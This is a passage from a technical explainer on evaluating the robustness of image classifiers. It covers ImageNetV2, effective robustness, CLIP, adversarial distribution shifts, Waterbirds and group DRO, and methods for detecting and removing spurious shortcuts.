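4. Report clean accuracy and the change for each corruption type, with the severities in an appendix, before giving any average. Yin and colleagues used speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, so even two averages over "15 corruptions" may not be comparable.
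5. Calculate uncertainty from the number of original pictures. The 75 versions of a photograph are not 75 independent tests, so a program that resamples the data should keep them together.

Adversarial attacks are best tested separately at first, because a model's resistance to attack can change independently of its resistance to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made predictions about 41% less likely to change between successive frames of a gradually altered picture.

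Testing only corrupted pictures under attack can even turn a loss into an apparent gain. In this example, the first row is close to what Nayyem and colleagues found for their LIME-refined network, and the other figures are invented:

| | Original network | Refined network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on corrupted pictures, no attack | 75% | 70% |
| Share of those that the attack breaks | 60% | 30% |
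| Correct on corrupted pictures under attack | 30% | 49% |

The last row shows a 19-point gain. All of it comes from resistance to the attack, since the refined network is five points worse at handling the corruption itself. Reporting accuracy on clean and corrupted images, each with and without the attack, would show this.

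## New test sets for ImageNet models and the effect of higher ordinary accuracy

Newly collected photographs differ from the original ImageNet test pictures in many ways at once, as do the pictures a classifier receives in real use. Adding fog to a picture with a program, by contrast, leaves its subject and composition unchanged. A network that improves on the original test pictures usually improves on new ones too, so evaluators need to separate that expected improvement from a gain in robustness.

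### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They gathered candidate pictures for each class from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for ImageNet, and kept only uploads from a similar period.
2. They showed grids of 48 pictures to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who selected the ones containing the class. Each grid included some original test pictures, and at least ten workers saw each one.
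3. For every picture, they calculated the selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
4. For each class, they picked ten candidates whose selection frequencies matched those of the original pictures, and removed wrong labels by hand.

The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. Accuracy on it was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

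One might suspect that years of tuning on the same test pictures had inflated the original scores. In that case, the newest and most heavily tuned networks should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the accuracies (in percent) followed a line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A network that scored three percentage points higher on the original test images scored about 3.3 points higher on the new ones. This makes it unlikely that more accurate networks had overfit the original test set more, although it doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy that affected all networks equally.

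The way Recht and colleagues chose among the candidates turned out to matter a great deal. They made three test sets from the same pool:

| Pictures chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

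The original pictures had a similar average selection frequency, 0.71, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matched set was harder, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of selection frequency. When seven out of ten workers select a picture, its true frequency is probably above 0.7 if it comes from ImageNet, which had already been filtered for recognisable pictures, and below 0.7 if it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool.

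In their simplified model, n is the number of workers, and α and β describe the unfiltered pool. A share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended distribution of frequencies, and the rest has the pool's distribution. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the set would be no easier than the unfiltered candidates.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected judgements from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that networks do much worse on new photographs of equal difficulty. Researchers can still use it to compare networks, since all are tested on the same pictures.

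### Effective and relative robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used unmodified pictures, such as ImageNetV2, video frames, and ObjectNet's photographs of objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Others used synthetic changes, including corruptions and PGD attacks.

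They fitted a line to the 78 networks with standard ImageNet training. On ImageNetV2 it explained almost all the variation in accuracy (r² = 1.00), and on ObjectNet 95% of it. Let β(a) be the shifted accuracy, meaning accuracy on the new data, that the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy a. Taori and colleagues define two measures:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

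relative robustness = shifted accuracy of the refined network − shifted accuracy of the original network

Suppose a refinement raises ordinary accuracy and also raises shifted accuracy from 64.0% to 66.5%, while the line predicts 66.2% for the refined network. Relative robustness is 2.5 points and effective robustness is 0.3 points. If the original network was exactly on the line, 2.2 of the 2.5 points would be expected from higher ordinary accuracy. If the original was already 0.3 points above the line, the refinement added no effective robustness, so evaluators should calculate effective robustness for both networks. With 10,000 pictures, an effective robustness of 0.3 points is also smaller than the standard error.

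A useful robustness refinement needs both positive relative robustness and positive effective robustness. If only relative robustness is positive, the network is more accurate on the new data, but any other way of raising ordinary accuracy might have worked as well. Effective robustness can be positive even when a refinement has made the network worse. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, note that mixing a classifier with random guesses raises its effective robustness, because random guesses are no less accurate on shifted data than on the original data.

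In tests by Recht and colleagues, a ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old pictures and 67.0% on the new ones. If it guessed at random on 55% of pictures, it would score about 35% and 30%. An older method with an ordinary accuracy of 35.1% scored 24.1% on the new pictures. The ResNet with random guesses would therefore appear to have about six points of effective robustness, even though its accuracy on the new pictures would have fallen by 37 points.

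Something similar happened with real refinements when Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on the worst frame from each short stretch of video. The networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50s. Frames from the same stretch look much alike, so these networks probably resist small changes. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that the standard networks still did better on the worst frames.

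Robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to new photographs. Among networks with robustness refinements or extra training data, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05. There were exceptions on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

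Training on much more data was the only refinement that helped on several kinds of new photographs, but it did not help reliably. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above the ImageNetV2 line, but one trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google was 0.23 points below it.

### Accuracy on the line, and the exceptions

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. A linear fit explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing the network design, the training time or the amount of training data from the same source usually moved a model along the line, not above it. Refinements that amount to better tuning should therefore raise accuracy on shifted data without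 raising effective robustness.

The fit is closer when both accuracies are first transformed with Φ⁻¹, the function that gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures in a test set has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under their assumptions,

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

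so the transformed accuracies on two test sets lie on a straight line. Suppose σ is 1 for both sets and the new pictures are harder by 0.5 on average. A network with 80% ordinary accuracy then scores 68.7% on them, and one with 90% scores 82.3%. The drop shrinks from 11.3 points to 7.7 although both networks are exactly on the line, which is why a smaller drop alone doesn't show extra robustness.

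Miller and colleagues analysed a different theoretical model, in which the shift moves the data in a random direction. With thousands of input dimensions, that direction is almost perpendicular to the one a linear classifier uses, so the shift affects all such classifiers in nearly the same way. The linear trend between original and shifted accuracy can fail if an attacker chooses the direction to target a particular classifier, or if extra training data contain information about the shift.

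They also found exceptions in practice:

- **Tissue samples from a new hospital.** Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread.
- **Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.** The line explained only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves, which supports the idea that the structure of a shift matters.
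- **Wildlife cameras in new places.** Networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs.

On ImageNet-A, the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy bends, because the test set's creators kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger ones each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) even reports cases where the trend reverses, and models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. Evaluators should therefore plot results from a set of ordinary models for each new test before using a line to judge a refinement.

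### The source of CLIP's gains

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first family of networks to score far above the ImageNet line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the web to match each picture with its caption. It can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification, by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Fang and colleagues report that CLIP's accuracy fell by about six points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with about twelve for most earlier networks.

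To test whether the captions were responsible, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and text with CLIP's method and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both networks followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP.

They then used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that hadn't been selected for ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on these reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted data. A network trained first on the pictures alone, and then on labels found by searching the captions for class names, reached 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. These experiments are good evidence that the gain came mainly from the choice of training pictures. Captions helped indirectly by letting them use pictures that nobody had labelled.

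But as with ImageNet-C, web data may help simply because they contain pictures much like the test pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that about 3.1% of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION also classified drawings with close matches in its training data much more accurately than those without.

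They tested this explanation by retraining CLIP on a reduced dataset:

1. Start with about 200 million LAION pictures and add the ImageNet training set.
2. For each test drawing, measure its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture.
3. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the drawing than that.
4. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

This removed 8.3 million pictures and lowered accuracy on the drawings from 50.21% to 44.78%. The network still scored 68.34% on ImageNet. At that score, the ImageNet line predicts only about 14% accuracy on the drawings, so the network's lead over the line shrank from roughly 36 points to about 31.

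Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on these drawings. But the experiment doesn't show that CLIP could recognise drawings without training on any. A drawing of a dog might be removed for being too close to a test picture, while drawings of other animals stayed in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that it is hard to say where a category like "sketch" ends. Their result is compatible with the conclusion of Fang and colleagues, since the diversity of web data includes its range of styles.

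More recent work suggests caution about applying CLIP's ImageNet results elsewhere. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to choose realistic corruptions for six practical settings, and finds large differences in robustness among CLIP-type models. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that most tests of vision-language models still use everyday photographs similar to the training data, and rarely vary the wording of questions. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A are still used, for example in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), to test a way of detecting vision-language models' mistakes.

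*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage over others can disappear when the same type of shift becomes only slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models also have this problem.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of line

Fine-tuning, or further training on the data for a particular task, tends to reduce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues in which it fell almost steadily as fine-tuning went on, while accuracy rose. Here is an invented example that uses the ImageNetV2 line:

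| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Shifted accuracy | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| Prediction from the line | 55.3% | 66.4% |
| Effective robustness | 6.7 points | 0.6 points |

Relative robustness is 5.0 points, so the network is more accurate on these new pictures than it was before fine-tuning. But it has lost almost all its lead over ordinary networks of the same accuracy, and it might do worse than before on a more severe shift.

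A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a network patterns that work better on the original test set than on new data. Miller and colleagues compared accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. ImageNet networks with no CIFAR-10 training had more similar accuracies on the two sets than ordinary CIFAR-10 networks did. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they followed the same line as the ordinary networks. On the wildlife photographs, however, fine-tuned networks followed a separate line, and the amount of weight decay also affected the result. A refinement that involves fine-tuning therefore needs a control with the same amount of plain fine-tuning and the same settings.

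The line depends on the training set, because ImageNet's test pictures resemble its own training pictures more than they resemble LAION's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 2.67% of the test pictures have near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set, while 0.14% have them in LAION-400M. For a network trained on LAION, even ordinary accuracy is therefore measured on somewhat shifted data, and comparing that network with the ImageNet line partly measures the difference in training data. If a refinement adds both a new loss and web pictures, a fairer line would come from networks trained on the same web pictures without the new loss.

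### Adversarial accuracy on new data and under new attacks

Researchers usually measure adversarial accuracy on the original test images with the kind of attack used in training. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the data and the attack separately for 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained. Their 23 data shifts were 15 corruption types and eight newly collected or otherwise different test sets, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tests on shifted data kept the usual perturbation budgets. AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many tests, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster and gave similar results.

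For the attack shifts, they kept the original pictures and used six attacks. Two of them limited changes by a norm but used a larger budget or a different norm from training. The other four changed colours, slightly warped the picture, or limited changes by how visible they are. These are the average drops in adversarial accuracy, in percentage points:

| Networks trained to resist | New data | New attacks |
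|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10 | 20 | 42 |
| ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet | 27 | 22 |

Mistakes that the networks make without any attack explain only part of the drop in adversarial accuracy on new data. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study had a clean accuracy of 93.2% and an adversarial accuracy of 70.7%. On shifted data, its clean accuracy averaged 76.0% and its adversarial accuracy averaged 44.4%. The attack therefore turned about 24% of the correct predictions into errors on the original pictures and about 42% on the shifted ones.

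Li and colleagues conclude that the most robust networks lose the most under these shifts, which is true in percentage points. Averaged over new data and new attacks, the top network's adversarial accuracy fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, and that of the weakest network in their main table fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. But both kept about 57% of their original adversarial accuracy, so their proportional losses were similar.

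For most data shifts, a straight-line fit to adversarial accuracy on the original images explained more than 90% of the variation in adversarial accuracy on the shifted images. On the project's website, Li and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier trend in RobustBench, which came from only 39 networks and three CIFAR-10 shifts. The fit was poorer for noise, fog and contrast shifts. Under Gaussian noise, one network lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy, compared with an average loss of nine. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy showed no clear relationship with adversarial accuracy on shifted data.

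Extending the lines to a perfect score on the original test estimates the highest score current methods could reach on new data. For ℓ∞ training, the estimate is 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These are long extrapolations, because no network is near 100% on the original test, and a new method might not follow the old line. The slopes are more useful for judging a refinement now. On foggy ImageNet pictures, the slope is only about 0.1, so a ten-point gain on the standard test predicts a gain of about one point on the foggy pictures.

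Robustness was harder to predict across different types of attack. Robustness under one norm and budget correlated with robustness under others, but on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ robustness barely correlated with robustness to warping or to one of the visibility-based attacks. A gain on RobustBench is therefore weak evidence of robustness to those attacks.

Li and colleagues also apply the formula for effective robustness to adversarial accuracy, using a line fitted to other networks under attack. Hypersphere embedding, a 2020 method that fixes the length of a network's features and weights, scored 16.2 points higher under new attacks than the line predicted from its ordinary adversarial accuracy. One network trained with this method ranked 70th in the standard test but third on new data with new attacks. These results could reflect a real advantage or gradient masking, and an adaptive attack would help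 to check which.

High accuracy on shifted data doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial attacks. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's corruption ranking, averaged 83.5% on the shifted CIFAR-10 data without an attack, while a PGD-trained ResNet-18 averaged 64.6%. Under attack on the original images, CARD-Deck scored 1.0% and the ResNet-18 scored 49.4%.

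## Removing a planted shortcut: Waterbirds and similar tests

A gain in accuracy on new photographs rarely shows which features a network has stopped using. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, a spurious feature that they add to the training pictures. Because they know where the feature is and which class it goes with, they can remove it from the test pictures or pair it with a different class. They can then check directly whether a refinement meant to stop the network from using the shortcut worked.

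### Decoy-MNIST and the penalty on marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, planted a shortcut in pictures of handwritten digits. Every picture in their Decoy-MNIST dataset has a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner. In the training pictures, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a dark one. In the test pictures, the shade is random. A small network that reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST scored 99.6% on the Decoy-MNIST training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures.

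Their remedy penalises the gradient at pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant. Leaving out ordinary weight decay, the loss for one picture is

L = −log p_y + λ₁ · Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ )²

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, y is the correct class, and A_d is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. The penalty resembles the one in the LIME-guided refinement, but here the marks come from a person who knows where the square is, and they can differ from picture to picture. With the squares marked, test accuracy on Decoy-MNIST rose to about the 96% of the ordinary network.

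Blacking out the marked pixels would presumably have worked too. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people may mark pixels imprecisely, and a penalty still lets the network use a wrongly marked pixel if that pixel is useful enough.

Choosing λ₁ is harder than usual because validation images from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a network that uses it still scores well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the two terms of the loss are similar in size. This method doesn't require any shortcut-free images, and it came close to the best setting in their tests.

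### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is a more realistic test, with photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and the background is the shortcut. Bird and background together define four groups. The accuracies in this table are invented:

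| Group | Training pictures | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96% |

Weighting each accuracy by its group's share gives an average of 96.9%, although the network misclassifies most waterbirds on land. If it misclassified all of them, the average would fall by only half a percentage point. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four figures, is 40%.

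In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on land and half on water, so that the rare groups have enough pictures for a usable estimate of accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting each of the four groups' accuracies by that group's share of the training set. A plain average over the test pictures would give the rare groups much more weight, so the two averages aren't comparable.

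They also proposed a refinement called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ in group g [ L(θ, x, y) ]

By itself this changes little in a large network, which can fit every training picture and bring the loss of all four groups close to zero. The method works much better when strong weight decay or a short training run prevents a perfect fit. These are the test accuracies of a ResNet-50, with the average first and the worst group second:

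| Training settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One epoch | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

When both methods train for one epoch, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 79 points higher than the ordinary network's 6.7%. Nobody would choose that network as a baseline, so the 26-point gain over the best ordinary network in the table is a better estimate of what group DRO adds.

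Worst-group accuracy is also biased downward, because the minimum tends to come from a group that scored below its true accuracy by chance. If four groups all had a true accuracy of 90% and the test had 100 pictures of each, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 87%. Reporting all four accuracies avoids this bias and shows whether the refined network's worst group is the same as the original's.

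### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds on land may still have learned to recognise waterbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that the features were fine and that the last layer, which turns them into class scores, gave too much weight to the background. Their method leaves the rest of the network alone:

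1. Train the network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take validation pictures with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and randomly choose equally many from each of the others. On Waterbirds this leaves about 500 pictures.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on these pictures, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
4. Repeat step 3 with ten random selections and average the weights.

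On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% listed for group DRO. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

The method needs group labels only for the validation pictures. It trains the new layer on half of these pictures, uses the other half to choose the strength of the penalty, and then trains the final version on all of them. The result is valid because the test pictures play no part in this, but the original network had no group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all competing methods use such labels at least for tuning.

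As a control, the team used the same labels to train a new last layer on features from an ImageNet network that had not been trained on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.7%, so most of the 18-point gain is available from balanced pictures and good general features. On CelebA the same control reached only 73.1%, so training on the task's own pictures mattered more there.

The gain also depends on the original network. With ten times as much weight decay, the original network scored 24.1% in the worst group and the retrained version scored 88.0%. The gain was 64 points instead of 18, although the final network was about five points worse.

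Retraining lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%. On pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, the refined network would make about three times as many mistakes as before. Retraining the last layer on a balanced part of the training set lowered average accuracy less, to 97.0%, with 90.2% on the worst group, but it requires group labels for the training pictures.

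Later work tries to relax these requirements. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) uses a detector to find likely shortcuts and then retrains the last layer to rely on them less. However, all but one of the correction methods in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still need group labels.

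### Attribution, output change and misleading shortcuts

There are three common ways to measure how much a network relies on a planted shortcut:

- **Attribution on the shortcut:** the share or size of the attribution that falls on its pixels.
- **Output change:** how much the prediction changes when someone adds or removes the shortcut and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
- **Misled accuracy:** accuracy on pictures where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

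A small example shows how they can come apart. Let c be the evidence from the bird and s the evidence from the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier predicts "waterbird" when its score is above zero. Here are an original classifier and three refinements:

| Score | Gradient for s | Change when s goes from −1 to +1 | Misled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + 3s (original) | 3 | 6 | 0% |
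| c + 3 · tanh(10s) | almost 0 | 6 | 0% |
| c + 1.5s | 1.5 | 3 | 0% |
| c + 0.5s | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |

tanh(10s) is saturated at −1 and +1, so a gradient penalty would be almost zero on every training picture, even though the background decides every prediction. The version with 1.5s halves both the attribution and the output change, but the background still outweighs the bird, and only the last refinement fixes the mistakes.

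The example is fairly realistic, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that a Waterbirds network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone.

Their results also show that removing a shortcut is a much easier test than reversing it. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 94% on birds against plain grey but 38.4% on the normal test set, where half the birds have a mismatched background. An evaluator who only removed the backgrounds would have concluded that the network hardly used them. Removing a shortcut can also introduce a new cue. In another dataset, the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 above the object. The team blacked out the digit, but they note that a network might mistake the empty space for a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a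 0.

### Explanation-guided correction in 2026

The same gap appears in real networks. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. Penalties on attributions raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies that showed only the clothing raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The extra copies helped most with squares and backgrounds, and less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

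Even these gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose each method's strength based on accuracy on the test pictures with random shortcuts. Ross and colleagues' rule for choosing λ₁ would have avoided this.

In medical imaging, Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained networks to recognise 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. They used Grad-CAM, an attribution method that produces a coarse heatmap from a network's internal features. For each abnormality in a picture, they kept the heatmap values G that were at least half the maximum and added the penalty

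1 − ( Σ G · M ) / ( Σ G )

where M is 1 inside the boxes for that abnormality and 0 elsewhere. If 30% of the retained heatmap lies inside the boxes, the penalty is 0.7. Keeping a separate map for each abnormality matters because one X-ray can show several, and a heatmap for an enlarged heart should not earn credit for highlighting a lung nodule.

In EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network, the share of the whole heatmap inside the correct boxes rose from 14.0% to 62.5%. Mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks pictures with an abnormality above those without it, rose from 0.635 to 0.669. Two of the three transformers also improved on this measure, and the third's score fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.535. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

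The heatmap result is less impressive than it seems, because training optimised nearly the same quantity that the test measured. Faruqui and Dubey say that it isn't direct evidence of causal faithfulness. The training and test X-rays also came from one dataset, so any shortcut they share would still help the model in the test. Adding a hospital tag to some X-rays and measuring how many predictions change would be a more direct check.

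An earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019), gives a reason for that check. In that study, using marked regions in training improved accuracy on shifted data, but the networks whose attributions moved most towards those regions were not reliably the ones that improved most.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All these corrections require someone to know what the shortcut is. LIME showed that the wolf classifier relied on snow, which suggests that attributions could also reveal unknown shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images of one class.

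To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they measured output change with a spurious score:

spurious score = share of pictures that the network assigns to the shortcut's class after the shortcut is added

The score counts only shortcut-free pictures that the network had assigned to another class. Networks that rely on the shortcut had to score above 0.85, and normal ones below 0.1.

Attributions highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but also when it didn't. The team used the similarity measure SSIM to compare each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for networks that used the tag and 0.56 for normal ones. On the dog photographs, the normal networks scored higher, 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the attribution methods reliably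 revealed the blur.

An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may also never look at an image that contains it. On hand X-rays without tags, the plain-gradient maps of the two kinds of network did differ, with a similarity of only 0.37. But someone with a single network has no other maps to compare, and its maps of untagged X-rays can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that used one was 4 without explanations and 3 with gradient maps. The maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. After a warning, the median rating was still 3 with gradient maps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity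 to a concept the user names, such as the tag.

Other explanation methods may do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares normal and faulty networks in a different way and argues that some methods can detect unknown shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and report that this exposes planted patches that ordinary attributions miss.

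Ross and colleagues suggested another approach that needs no hand-marked pixels. They train a network, find the pixels where its gradient is largest, and train a second network with a penalty for relying on them. Repeating this produces several networks that use different features, and an expert can choose among them. On Decoy-MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy. The expert still has to recognise the right features, which is difficult for some medical shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes Alzheimer's classifiers that use signs of a patient's sex or race in brain scans, even where people can't see those signs.

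### Several shortcuts at once

Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, reports this as an earlier finding and lists the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem. A penalty on the background raises the loss on pictures the network had classified by their background, and training then increases the weight of any other feature that predicts the label. A photographer's watermark reduces the loss as much as the bird does if it is equally predictive.

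Suppose both the background and a watermark go with the label in training, and a refinement targets only the background. These accuracies are invented:

| Background | Watermark | Original | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 99% | 98% |
| Misleading | Helpful | 70% | 92% |
| Helpful | Misleading | 85% | 65% |
| Misleading | Misleading | 45% | 50% |

A test that reversed only the background would show the refined network gaining 22 points. But the network loses 20 points when only the watermark is reversed, and it is hardly better than the original when both are reversed.

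*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) points out a second shortcut in Waterbirds besides the background. About 77% of the training pictures show landbirds, so always predicting "landbird" works fairly well. Both shortcuts lead to the wrong answer for waterbirds on land, so a low score on that group doesn't show which one is responsible. Last-layer retraining on four equal-sized groups removes both at once. A control that balanced the two kinds of bird but kept their usual backgrounds would show how much of the gain comes from removing each shortcut.

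Real shortcuts may also vary from picture to picture. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) criticises an earlier method for averaging attributions over a whole dataset, which makes sense only if the shortcut is always in the same place.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because each additional yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups. Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO on CelebA with 64 groups, defined by hair colour and five other attributes. They used lipstick in place of gender, the actual shortcut, and added four distractions, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. A rough guess at the shortcut therefore achieved most of the gain, although lipstick is an unusually good stand-in for gender.
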